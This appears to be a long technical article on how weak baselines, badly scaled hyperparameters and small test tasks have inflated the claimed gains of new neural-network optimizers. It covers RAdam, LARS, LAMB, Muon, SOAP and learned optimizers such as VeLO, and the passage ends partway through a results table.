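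For their baselines, they tried 36 learning rates for each optimizer and repeated the best one ten times. They kept the learning rate constant and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. SGD with momentum came first on CIFAR-100, and plain SGD came first on *War and Peace*. Choi and colleagues got the same winners when they tuned only the learning rate, although SGD's lead on *War and Peace* was smaller. After they tuned the schedule and all the other settings, Adam was best on both tasks, momentum was second and SGD was last. The tasks could distinguish the optimizers, so the problem here was the tuning.

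Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig used DeepOBS for a much larger study, *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2021). They listed well over a hundred published optimizers and tested fifteen popular ones at four tuning budgets. No optimizer was clearly best across the tasks, and Adam remained competitive with the newer methods. Trying several optimizers with default settings worked about as well as tuning a single one.

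Dahl and colleagues object that most of these tasks were small, and that results on small tasks don't always carry over to larger models and datasets. The search spaces are another weakness, because Schmidt and colleagues chose them from statements in the original papers, and the inventors might have chosen better ones if they had been competing. The study is good evidence that no newer method was an easy improvement on Adam for small networks, but weaker evidence about large ones, since small tasks can hide differences between optimizers, as CIFAR-10 did for Choi and colleagues.

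### RAdam and learning rate warmup

Adam often needs a learning rate warmup. RAdam, or rectified Adam, is based on the idea that this need comes from v, the average squared gradient. At the first step, v and the average gradient, m, are based on a single gradient, so m / √v is 1 or −1 and every weight moves by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. v remains noisy for some time afterwards, and RAdam scales the early steps to allow for this noise.

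*On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond* (2019), which introduced RAdam, did not show a large gain over warmup. On three translation datasets, RAdam did about as well as Adam with warmup. On CIFAR-10, RAdam's best accuracy was 91.38% and that of Adam with warmup was 91.29%, a difference of nine test images. The more interesting claim was that RAdam needs less tuning. At a learning rate of 0.1, RAdam reached 91.06%, while Adam with 100 steps of warmup reached 90.13%.

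Ma and Yarats retested RAdam in 2021 and, according to Dahl and colleagues, found that Adam with a suitable warmup did as well or slightly better on similar tasks. Ma and Yarats also showed that RAdam is roughly equivalent to four steps of SGD with momentum followed by Adam with a built-in warmup of about 2 / (1 − β₂) steps, where 1 − β₂ is the weight of the newest squared gradient in v. With the usual β₂ of 0.999, that is about 2,000 steps, so the 100-step warmup in the CIFAR-10 comparison was very short.

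The formula also gives Adam users a warmup length without tuning, which removes much of RAdam's claimed advantage. The Ranger21 optimizer, which combines several published techniques, uses the formula in place of RAdam. *Ranger21* (2021) reports that the formula behaved similarly and was much simpler to implement.

RAdam's claim failed mainly because its baseline was weak. The tasks played a smaller part, because they did not show that RAdam's built-in warmup can be too short. *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (2024) used a β₂ for which RAdam's formula gives only 40 warmup steps. RAdam with weight decay beat AdamW without warmup but did worse than AdamW with a longer warmup, and even 100 steps were too few for the best result. Noise in v, Adam's second-moment estimate, can't fully explain the need for warmup, since SGD doesn't use v and still needs warmup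 in some settings. RAdam's inventors were right that large early steps can do harm, but ordinary warmup deals with the problem at least as well.

### LARS and LAMB

Large batches let many processors share the work of each training step. Yang You and colleagues proposed two optimizers for large-batch training, LARS in 2017 and LAMB in 2019. LARS adds layer-wise normalization to SGD with momentum, rescaling each layer's update to suit the size of that layer's weights. LAMB does the same for Adam. With LAMB, they cut the training time of BERT, a language model, from three days to 76 minutes, and claimed that Adam could not match LAMB at batch sizes above 16,384.

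LARS became the standard optimizer for training ResNet-50 in MLPerf, a contest between computer systems. But the original LARS experiments on ResNet-50 didn't compare it with any other optimizer at the same batch size. MLPerf didn't provide that comparison either, because its rules restrict the choice of optimizer and entrants had little reason to look for alternatives.

In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) made the missing comparison between LARS and Nesterov momentum. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times with each optimizer, using batches of 32,768 images and aiming for the MLPerf target of 75.9% accuracy within 2,512 steps. Both optimizers had a median accuracy of 75.97%. LARS reached the target in 35 runs and Nesterov momentum in 34.

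Getting Nesterov momentum to reach the target took a lot of tuning. It needed several undocumented tricks from the existing LARS program, such as leaving some of the network's parameters out of the regularization. It also needed a different warmup from LARS. Nesterov momentum reached 75.92% accuracy when the learning rate rose with the square of the step number and 75.79% when it rose linearly, while LARS reached 75.69% and 75.97% respectively. A researcher who gave both methods the LARS schedule would have wrongly concluded that Nesterov momentum could not reach the target.

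Nado and colleagues tuned Adam on BERT and compared its F1 score with the published scores for LAMB. F1 measures how well the trained model answers questions about a text.

| Batch size | Steps | LAMB | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 15,625 | 91.48 | 91.58 |
| 65,536, then 32,768 | 8,599 | 90.58 | 91.04 |
| 65,536 | 7,818 | no result | 90.46 |

The old Adam baseline had two faults besides its tuning. It came from public BERT code that omitted Adam's standard correction for the first steps, and a bug made the learning rate jump at the end of warmup. The table refutes the claim that Adam fails at these batch sizes, but it doesn't prove that Adam is better than LAMB, because Nado and colleagues did not retune LAMB.

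The tasks were not too easy in either case. The strict limit on steps made a fair comparison harder, because small errors in the schedule mattered more. When Nado and colleagues allowed 6,000 steps on ResNet-50, Nesterov momentum reached 76.7% accuracy, LARS 76.9% and Adam up to 76.4%, all with a simple cosine schedule and little tuning. LAMB reached 76.3% when Adam updated some of the parameters, but only 27.3% when LAMB updated all of them.

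LARS and LAMB work, and both found other users, but the claim that large batches require a special optimizer failed. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, mentions LARS in image models that learn without labels. Layer-wise normalization may also be useful as a regularizer, since in the ResNet-50 comparison LARS had lower training accuracy than Nesterov momentum (78.1% against 79.0%) but about the same accuracy on new images.

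### The deep autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The deep autoencoder became a standard test for non-diagonal optimizers, which account for how the gradients of different weights are related. Diagonal optimizers, such as Adam and RMSProp, scale each weight's update separately. In 2010, James Martens showed that truncated Newton, a non-diagonal method, performed much better on this task than the simpler nonlinear conjugate gradient method.

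The autoencoder task is small by current standards. In the MNIST version described in *Second-Order Optimization for Non-Convex Machine Learning* (2017), the network reduces 784 pixels to 30 numbers and has about 2.8 million weights. Later papers still found wide gaps between optimizers on this task. In *Scalable Second Order Optimization for Deep Learning* (2020), Shampoo, K-FAC and another non-diagonal method performed about equally well on three autoencoder tasks, and "far better than first order optimizers".

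In *LocoProp*, Amid, Anil and Warmuth (2021) tuned the diagonal methods much more. They ran up to 4,096 trials per experiment on the standard network, varying the learning rate, both running averages and ε, and used a schedule with warmup and decay. The whole study took about 15,000 GPU hours. RMSProp with momentum did far better than earlier papers had reported, and its gap to K-FAC and Shampoo was smaller but, in their words, "still significant". Their own method, LocoProp, improves on RMSProp by taking several small steps within each layer. A stronger RMSProp made that improvement look smaller, so they had no motive to exaggerate RMSProp's results.

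Weak baselines therefore account for only part of the original gap. The task's weakness was that it represented other tasks poorly, not that it was so easy that every method reached the best possible loss. When Amid and colleagues replaced the network's tanh functions with ReLU, K-FAC ended with a higher loss than RMSProp, while Shampoo beat every other method. K-FAC also did badly on Fashion-MNIST, but well on CURVES, a set of artificial drawings. A batch of 1,000 is large for MNIST and might have favoured the non-diagonal methods, but the results with batches of 100 looked similar.

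Optimizers were usually scored on training loss, which was also a problem. Amid and colleagues, like many before them, tuned for training loss and kept weight decay fixed. The networks overfitted, and those trained with non-diagonal methods or LocoProp generally did poorly on new images. Results on the autoencoder could show that a method was good at lowering a difficult training loss, but not that it would produce a better network.

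Non-diagonal methods proved useful on other tasks. Shampoo's developers later tested it against tuned baselines in translation, language modelling, recommendation and image classification, and a version of Shampoo won a track of the 2024 AlgoPerf competition.

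## Do gains on small language models survive at larger scale?

Most new optimizers are now designed for language models. Researchers usually test them on models with 100 million to 1 billion weights, while the largest have hundreds of billions. In 2025, Wen and colleagues found that the best speedups over AdamW shrank from 1.4× to 1.1× as models grew. Later experiments suggest that training settings poorly adjusted for model size caused at least part of that decline.

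### Why researchers test on small models

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. If the amount of text grows in proportion to the model, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computation. A fair comparison also needs many runs, because each optimizer needs its own tuning. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million weights, which took about 30,000 GPU hours. The same study with models ten times larger would take about three million GPU hours.

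Researchers tune small models and carry the settings over to larger ones. This is risky because the best settings depend on model size and run length. Under Step Law, a published formula, the best learning rate is 1.79 · N^(−0.713) · D^(0.307) and the best batch size is 0.58 · D^(0.571), where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. If N and D both rise tenfold, the learning rate should fall by about 60% and the batch size should nearly quadruple.

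Formulas for choosing learning rates can fail outside the range of model sizes they were fitted to. Step Law was fitted to models with 59 million to 1 billion weights. In *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026) tested it on models with 0.25 to 2 million weights and found that the learning rates it gave were typically four times too high.

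Training on more tokens per weight also changes the best weight decay. On a model with 124 million weights, Semenov and colleagues found that AdamW did better with a weight decay of 0.5 than with the usual 0.1, except on the longest runs. Larger batches tend to favour matrix-based optimizers, as explained earlier.

The learning rate schedule can also favour one optimizer. In most of their runs, Muon did best with a learning rate that stayed constant until a final decline, while AdamW and most other methods did best with a cosine schedule. Using the better schedule generally saved less than 5% of the computation, but that could account for nearly half of a 1.1× speedup.

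### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-known test at this size is the NanoGPT speedrun, or modded-nanogpt. Entrants train a model with 124 million weights on eight H100 GPUs until its validation loss reaches 3.28, and the shortest time wins. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the starting time in 2024 was 45 minutes. The record had fallen to about 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. Wang (2026) reports a time of 77.34 seconds in June 2026.

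The speedrun contest made Muon widely known. PyTorch reports that Muon improved training speed over AdamW by 35% in the speedrun and by about 25% on a model with 1.5 billion weights. But this accounts for only a small part of the 15-fold drop in the speedrun's training time, from 45 minutes to 3. Entrants also changed how the model encodes word positions, replaced its activation function, added skip connections, limited how far back its attention could look and used less precise arithmetic.

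The record times are hard to interpret because they reflect changes to both the model and the optimizer. Kasimbeg and colleagues also object that such short runs give an incomplete picture of longer ones. AlgoPerf's language modelling task avoids the first problem by fixing the model. Muon came sixth overall in AlgoPerf's 2026 results.

The speedrun now has a separate competition, Track 3, that also fixes the model. As Prime Intellect describes it, entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning rate, schedule, weight decay and starting weights. The winner is the entry that reaches the target loss in the fewest steps, however long each step takes.

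*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) lists results in which AdamW needed 5,625 steps, a tuned version of Muon 3,325, and NorMuon, a variant of Muon, 3,250. On these figures, Muon's speedup over AdamW is 1.69×. However, the AdamW figure comes from a single run, and the speedup is well above any that Wen and colleagues found with a carefully tuned baseline.

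Tuning matters just as much when comparing the newer methods with each other. In a post collected by Backlist, a contributor reports reducing Muon's step count from 3,325 to 3,250 with better hyperparameters alone. That 75-step reduction is as large as NorMuon's lead.

### Wen and colleagues' tests up to 1.2 billion weights

Wen and colleagues suspected that weak baselines and a narrow range of tests had inflated the published speedups. Many papers had taken their AdamW settings from the 2020 recipe for GPT-3. On a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW twice as fast, the same speedup that several new optimizers had claimed.

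They compared eleven optimizers:

| Type | Optimizers |
|---|---|
| Baseline | AdamW |
| AdamW variants that reduce noise in the updates | NAdamW, MARS, Cautious |
| Methods that save memory | Lion, Adam-mini |
| Matrix-based optimizers | Muon, Scion, Kron, SOAP |
| Methods that estimate the curvature for each weight | Sophia |

The models had 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion weights, and the runs used one, two, four or eight times the Chinchilla amount of text. At 1.2 billion weights, the comparison covered only AdamW, NAdamW, Muon and SOAP.

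The tuning had three stages. In the first, Wen and colleagues changed one hyperparameter at a time, keeping the new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, until no change met that threshold. They did this for every optimizer in six settings, which were the three smaller models at the Chinchilla amount of training data and the smallest model at two, four and eight times that amount. In one example, a longer warmup and a smaller batch lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263.

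Next, they identified the hyperparameters whose best values changed with scale and retuned only those in six more settings. They then fitted a formula to all twelve results and used it to choose hyperparameters for the largest model. To check the formula, they ran a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion weights, and the predicted hyperparameters gave a loss within 0.003 of the best one found.

No optimizer was more than 1.4× as fast as AdamW. The matrix-based optimizers were about 1.3× as fast on models with up to 520 million weights, and the others averaged less than 1.2×. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon and SOAP were only about 1.1× as fast, and so was NAdamW, a much simpler change to AdamW. Muon and NAdamW reached a better loss than AdamW but didn't score higher on benchmarks. After 193 billion tokens, the average over ten tests was 67.2 for AdamW, 67.0 for Muon and 66.7 for NAdamW.

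These speedups measure savings in training tokens, not in training time. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that matrix-based optimizers, with good software, add less than 10% to the time per step. An overhead close to 10% would cancel almost all of a 1.1× speedup.

The speedups of Muon, SOAP and Kron shrank with larger models but grew with more training text, although Muon's grew more slowly. At 16 times the Chinchilla amount, SOAP beat Muon on the models with 130 million and 300 million weights, and NAdamW also beat Muon on the smaller one. Wen and colleagues suggest that SOAP and Kron benefit from their running averages of squared gradients, which Muon doesn't keep.

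They also fitted curves to 16 runs with AdamW and Muon to predict results for larger models. The curves put Muon slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion weights and the Chinchilla amount of text. A model of that size is nearly six times as large as their largest, so the prediction is much less certain than the measurements.

The loss curves of different optimizers can cross as the learning rate falls, partly because of noise. While the learning rate is high, noise keeps the loss above the level the run will eventually reach. Settings that reduce this noise can give a lower loss in the middle of training but a higher one once the learning rate drops. Wen and colleagues show a case in which changing only the weight decay made the loss fall faster at first and level off later.

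A fault in the data can also weaken the baseline. Sophia's developers tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their program didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than usual. With properly shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below 500 million weights.

### A second benchmark with different winners

Semenov and colleagues tested a similar range of optimizers but got a different ranking. They used ordinary language models with 124, 210, 583 and 720 million weights, and batches of 16,000 to 2 million tokens. They also trained a 520-million-weight mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. They usually tuned each optimizer near the amount of text that the Chinchilla scaling rule recommends, then kept most settings for longer runs, but for the smallest model they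 retuned at 16.8 billion tokens.

| Model | Batch size (tokens) | Leading methods in long runs |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 16,000 | AdEMAMix |
| 124 million weights | 131,000 | AdEMAMix, with ADOPT, SOAP and D-Muon close behind |
| 124 million weights | 262,000 | AdEMAMix, then MARS |
| 720 million weights | 1 million | AdEMAMix and MARS |
| Mixture of experts, 520 million weights | 131,000 | SOAP ahead of AdEMAMix |

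AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower running average of the gradients to AdamW, and ADOPT changes the order of Adam's calculations. D-Muon is Muon with weight decay on all weights. The original Muon applied no weight decay to its matrices, and Semenov and colleagues found that it did worse relative to other optimizers as models grew, while D-Muon did well at every size.

The rankings also depended on run length. On the smallest model with the smallest batches, D-Muon was best after 1 billion tokens, but AdEMAMix overtook it in longer runs. On the model with 720 million weights, SOAP beat AdamW up to the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and then AdamW overtook SOAP. Wen and colleagues had found instead that SOAP gained on AdamW in longer runs.

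Whether SOAP or AdamW did better depended on the settings. Semenov and colleagues tested both on the model with 583 million weights, in conditions close to those of the SOAP paper. They lowered the learning rate to 1% of its peak by the end of the run instead of 10%, used a larger weight decay and removed an extra term from the loss. With these changes, AdamW did better than SOAP, reversing the published result.

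The two studies disagree most clearly about MARS. Wen and colleagues found that matrix-based optimizers beat it, while Semenov and colleagues placed it well ahead of D-Muon at 720 million weights. Wen and colleagues think batch size is the main reason. They used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, and they argue that MARS has an advantage with small, noisy batches.

This doesn't fit Semenov and colleagues' results very well, because MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as the batches grew. A more plausible reason is that they used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 for the largest model, some of them carried over from smaller models. Wen and colleagues found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked better on a model of similar size, and they also tuned Muon's learning rate for the word embeddings separately.

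Neither study can settle which optimizer is best overall. Wen and colleagues didn't test AdEMAMix, and Semenov and colleagues didn't test NAdamW, which matched Muon at 1.2 billion weights in Wen and colleagues' study. Both groups found that MARS improves on AdamW and that every optimizer needs weight decay and a low final learning rate.

### Badly scaled settings as a rival explanation

A speedup can shrink on larger models because the new optimizer's settings no longer suit them. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that this explains the decline. They note that a language model's loss falls very slowly as the amount of computation, C, increases, roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05). A 2% difference in loss therefore corresponds to a difference of about 40% in computation, so a small tuning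 error can hide a large speedup.

AdamW and Muon need different learning rate adjustments as a network gets wider. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient. In a layer with d inputs, these moves tend to add up, so the layer's output changes by about η · d. To keep that change constant, η must be proportional to 1/d. Muon's update matrix has singular values close to one, so it changes the output of a square layer by about the same amount at any width, and its learning rate can stay the same. Choosing learning rates to keep these output changes constant across widths is called the maximal update parameterization, or µP.

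Weight decay also needs adjusting as models get wider. In the usual formula, each weight shrinks by the fraction η · λ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay setting. Qiu and colleagues found that the best fraction falls as 1/width for every optimizer they tested. A constant λ achieves this with AdamW, because η falls as width grows, but with Muon η stays the same, so a constant λ shrinks the weights too quickly in wide models.

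They tested these rules on four models with 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, using the same widths and depths as Wen and colleagues. They tuned extensively on the smallest model, then used the rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for the others. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were all about 1.4× as fast as AdamW at every size. When they kept the settings constant instead, the speedup fell quickly as the models grew. When they scaled both Muon's learning rate and its weight decay as 1/width, which works for AdamW, Muon's speedup on the largest model was below 1.1×.

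The AdamW baseline seems sound, because Qiu and colleagues tried halving and doubling the learning rate and weight decay for each optimizer on the larger models, and no change helped. However, they trained on only 20 tokens per weight, and their speedups don't count the optimizer's own calculations. Their batches were small, about 131,000 tokens, so they expect larger gains with the bigger batches common in practice.

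Wen and colleagues predicted new learning rates for their largest model, but they left Muon's weight decay the same because they had classed the learning rate as the only Muon setting that needed to change with scale. The largest model had 1.2 billion weights and was three times as wide as the smallest. At that size, they fully checked the predicted settings only for AdamW.

Their test for whether a setting needed to change also accepted settings whose loss was up to 0.0064 above the best. Qiu and colleagues estimate that, at a loss of about 3, this difference is equivalent to roughly 4% of the computation. A poorly chosen weight decay for Muon could therefore explain some of the fall in its speedup to 1.1×, although nobody has shown that it explains all of it.

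A later method from Wen's own group supports this explanation. In their 2026 follow-up, Wen and colleagues replaced weight decay with Hyperball, which keeps the size of each weight matrix fixed:

W ← R · Normalize(W − η · R · Normalize(u))

Here W is the weight matrix, u is the update from Muon or Adam, and R is the Frobenius norm of W at the start of training (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Normalize divides a matrix by its norm. Each step therefore keeps the norm of W at R and changes only its direction, by an amount that depends on η.

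Ordinary weight decay only indirectly controls how fast a weight matrix turns during training. Updates tend to increase the matrix's norm, and weight decay shrinks it until the two effects balance. In a simple model with random, unrelated updates, the matrix then turns by about √(2ηλ) per step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. If η and λ stay constant as the network gets wider, the matrix keeps turning at the same rate, even if the wider network needs it to turn more slowly.

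On models with 1.2 billion weights, Muon with ordinary weight decay was again about 10% faster than AdamW. With Hyperball, it was 20% to 30% faster, and the gain grew in longer runs. This suggests part of the earlier decline came from the method used to control the size of the model's weights. Some of the improvement may come from Hyperball rather than Muon, since Hyperball can also help Adam. On Track 3 of the speedrun, Hyperball reduced the number of steps Adam needed from 5,625 to 4,875 but left Muon's at 3,325.

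*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) shows that tuning can reverse the apparent effect of model size. Xin compared ordinary Muon with a version that scales its weight decay. The new version reduced computation by a factor of 1.52 when both used the same settings, but by only 1.03 when each was tuned separately.

Xin then increased the number of active weights by a factor of eight. The new version's advantage shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte of text with shared settings, but grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 with separate tuning. The shared settings therefore both exaggerated the benefit and gave the wrong trend. A rule for weight decay based on the two smallest models gave values 1.3 to 1.5 times too high for the third, so even a fitted rule needs checking at the next size.

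### Muon in large training runs

Developers have trained some very large models with Muon. Moonshot AI made an early case for this in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025). The company added weight decay to Muon and scaled its updates to match the typical size of AdamW's. In its tests, Muon needed about 52% as much computation as AdamW for similar performance, a speedup of nearly 2×.

Those tests used models with 400 million to 1.5 billion weights and the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. Wen and colleagues object that Moonshot used the same learning rate and weight decay for both optimizers and compared some runs before they had finished, which they think can make a new optimizer look better than it is. Qiu and colleagues object that matching AdamW's update size gives Muon the wrong learning rate as models get wider, which would make Muon look worse on larger models. Confirming the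 2× figure therefore requires tuning each optimizer separately before comparing them.

Moonshot AI used Muon to train Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight is a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion weights, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. Moonshot compared it with public models of similar size, such as the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3. Those models differ from Moonlight in architecture and training data as well as optimizer, so the comparison doesn't show how much Muon contributed to Moonlight's results.

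Developers have since used Muon to train larger models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with it on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss, and that the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 also used it. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights and GLM-5 has 744 billion. These runs show that Muon can be stable and practical at this scale. They don't show whether Muon trains faster than AdamW, which would require a matching AdamW run.

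*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) compared Muon and AdamW on models with 1, 2 and 4 billion weights. On each model, AdamW needed about 2 billion more tokens than Muon to reach a loss of 3.2. That is probably an easy target for models of this size, since the NanoGPT speedrun's model reaches 3.28 with 124 million weights, although on different data. The result may therefore reflect early training more than a full run.

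The most informative large comparison comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens, and another with 72 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens. The models used about 3 billion and 8 billion weights per token, respectively. The table gives benchmark scores as percentages, where higher is better.

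| Test | 30 billion, AdamW | 30 billion, Muon | 72 billion, AdamW | 72 billion, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Harder knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 54.5 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Coding, average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics, average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common sense, average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Muon did as well or better on most tests, but AdamW was clearly ahead in mathematics on the larger model. Both optimizers used batches of 25 million tokens on the smaller model. On the larger model, Muon's batches were twice as big as AdamW's and grew gradually at the start of training, so the two runs differed in batch schedule as well as optimizer. Muon still had the lower loss, although larger batches usually make it harder to reach a given loss with the same amount of text.

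These batches were at least 60 times as large as the smallest ones Wen and colleagues used. Consistent with the earlier results on batch size, Khona and colleagues report that AdamW got worse as the batches grew, while Muon and SOAP kept working well with batches of up to 100 million tokens.

The tuning was less thorough than in the smaller studies. Khona and colleagues scaled Muon's updates to match AdamW's typical update size, and used the same learning rate and a weight decay of 0.1 for both optimizers. Qiu and colleagues criticise a similar approach. The comparison shows that Muon can beat a working AdamW recipe at this scale, but it doesn't measure how large Muon's advantage would be if both were fully tuned.

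Instability that looks minor on a small model can be serious on a larger one. The standard version of SOAP saves time by using slightly old information about the gradients. On a model with 621 million weights, this made the loss fluctuate early in training, but it later settled. On a model with 8 billion weights, the same version failed and ended up much worse than AdamW. Khona and colleagues fixed this by updating SOAP's information at every step and including the latest gradient. With a further improvement to its statistics, SOAP did slightly better than Muon.

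### Late 2026 results on training time and fine-tuning

As of December 2026, the best-tuned comparisons of Muon and AdamW used models with at most about 1.4 billion weights, with speedups of roughly 1.1× to 1.4×. On larger models, Muon often had a lower loss, but the size of the speedup was uncertain. For example, Wen and colleagues trained models with 8 billion weights on 159 billion tokens. Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but Wen and colleagues chose the hyperparameters for both by hand.

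*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) tested two small language models and two image classifiers. Muon won every main comparison with equal amounts of data, but AdamW was faster on the language models in wall-clock time. Muon's own calculations took more than half of the training time in the version tested.

Muon's extra time can be much smaller in large runs. NVIDIA measured how much computation each GPU completed per second, not counting the optimizer's own. The rate was about 2% lower with Muon than with AdamW for Kimi K2, and about 4% lower for a model with 30 billion weights. A small test with basic software can therefore make Muon look slower than it would be in a large run, even if the test measures the loss correctly.

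A speedup measured on large models can still be misleading. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on image-generation models, not language models, at four sizes from 1.3 to 15 billion weights. Muon had a lower loss after the same number of steps at every size. But its steps took longer, so AdamW reached the same intermediate losses sooner in wall-clock time.

An optimizer that lowers pretraining loss faster may not produce a better finished model. Developers usually fine-tune a model after pretraining, training it further on a narrower set of examples. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining text, models pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon. In larger models, this reversal happened at fewer tokens per weight.

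Li and colleagues link this to how far a model scores the correct next token above the wrong ones, relative to how widely the wrong tokens' scores vary. When this ratio is larger, small changes during fine-tuning are less likely to push a wrong token above the correct one. Models trained with Muon had the higher ratio after short pretraining runs, while those trained with AdamW had the higher ratio after long runs. A short test on a small model could therefore favour Muon even if AdamW would produce the better fine-tuned model after a long run.

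## What happens when an optimizer is itself learned or searched for on small tasks?

People designed most of the optimizers discussed so far, but researchers can also train a neural network to produce a model's updates or have a program try thousands of candidate update rules. Scoring each candidate means training a model with it, so the tasks have to be small.

Easy tasks are a more serious problem when an optimizer is learned or searched for, because researchers use the same small tasks to choose the optimizer and to argue that it works. Hand-designed optimizers usually start from an idea about gradients or curvature, which gives some reason to expect them to work elsewhere. A search keeps whatever scores well, including rules that depend on quirks of the tasks, such as short training runs. Because the winner was selected for its score on those tasks, that score is weak evidence of how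 it will do on others.

### How a learned optimizer works

SGD moves each weight by η · g, so it has only one adjustable number, the learning rate. A learned optimizer replaces that formula with a small neural network, U:

w ← w − U(g, m, v, …; θ)

The network takes in the gradient g and other information, such as Adam's running averages m and v. Its own weights, θ, determine what it does with them. The same small network usually handles every weight of the model, so it can train models of any size.

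Finding a good θ takes two nested loops. In the inner loop, the learned optimizer trains a model on some task. A meta-loss then scores the run, for example by the average training loss, the final training loss or the validation loss. The outer loop, called meta-training, adjusts θ to lower the meta-loss over many tasks.

The meta-loss depends on θ through every step of the inner loop, which makes its gradient hard to compute directly. Many researchers estimate it with evolution strategies instead. They add random noise ε to θ, run the inner loop with θ + ε and again with θ − ε, and compare the two meta-losses:

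estimated gradient = average of ε · [L(θ + ε) − L(θ − ε)] / (2σ²)

Here L is the meta-loss and σ² is the variance of the noise. Each estimate needs many inner runs, and meta-training needs many thousands of estimates, so the inner runs cannot take days.

Researchers can save time by stopping the inner runs early, but this changes what the optimizer learns. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, warn that the best optimizer parameters for a shortened run may differ from the best ones for a full run. Andrychowicz and colleagues (2016) computed the meta-training gradients for their well-known learned optimizer over only 20 steps at a time.

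### From tiny tasks to VeLO

Most early learned optimizers were trained on one task or a handful. In 2020, Metz and colleagues trained one on about 6,000 tasks, including small image classifiers, language models and simple mathematical functions. They left out any task that took more than 100 milliseconds per training step. Training on more tasks clearly improved results on new tasks of the same kind, where the finished optimizer did slightly better on average than Adam with a tuned learning rate.

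The advantage disappeared on less familiar tasks. On small CIFAR-10 networks, training diverged as the settings moved further from those used in meta-training. With a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the learned optimizer did about as well as Adam and momentum. With a 35-layer ResNet on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, it did slightly worse. Only the learning rates of Adam and momentum were tuned, and Metz and colleagues expected better schedules and data augmentation to improve both baselines.

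Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, tried to solve the problem by scaling up meta-training, using about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU-month is one of Google's AI chips running for a month). VeLO uses a larger network for each weight matrix to set up a tiny network for each weight. The larger network also receives the current loss and the fraction of training completed, so VeLO can set its own learning rate schedule. The user supplies only the planned number of steps.

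Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on a new set of 83 tasks called VeLOdrome. It was faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on every task, more than 4× as fast on about half and more than 16× on 14%. A single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 NAdamW settings on over 85% of tasks, so a weak Adam baseline can't explain the whole result. But each task took under an hour on one chip, and they describe the tasks as similar to those used in meta-training.

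They also tested VeLO on harder tasks and reported its failures in some detail:

- **Model size:** VeLO fell behind on models above about 500 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned baseline with batches a quarter of the size. Few meta-training tasks had even 25 million weights.
- **Run length:** Meta-training covered runs of up to 200,000 steps. On a model of crystal energies, VeLO was far better than a tuned baseline up to about 150,000 steps, but at 200,000 steps its own result got worse.
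- **Kind of task:** Meta-training included no reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In one such test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still.

### The independent test of VeLO

VeLO also matched or beat the best of 20 Adam settings, judged by training loss, on five of six tasks from an early version of AlgoPerf. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, then ran their own test of VeLO on four AlgoPerf tasks: ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ad-click prediction, reconstruction of medical scans, and prediction of molecular properties.

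They compared VeLO with five ordinary optimizers at default settings. They set the training and validation targets from the best median result after 75% of the time limit. The table shows how many of the four targets each method reached within the limit, and its overall speed score from 0 to 1.

| Method | Training targets | Training score | Validation targets | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
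| Adam | 4 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 2 | 0.36 | 2 | 0.49 |
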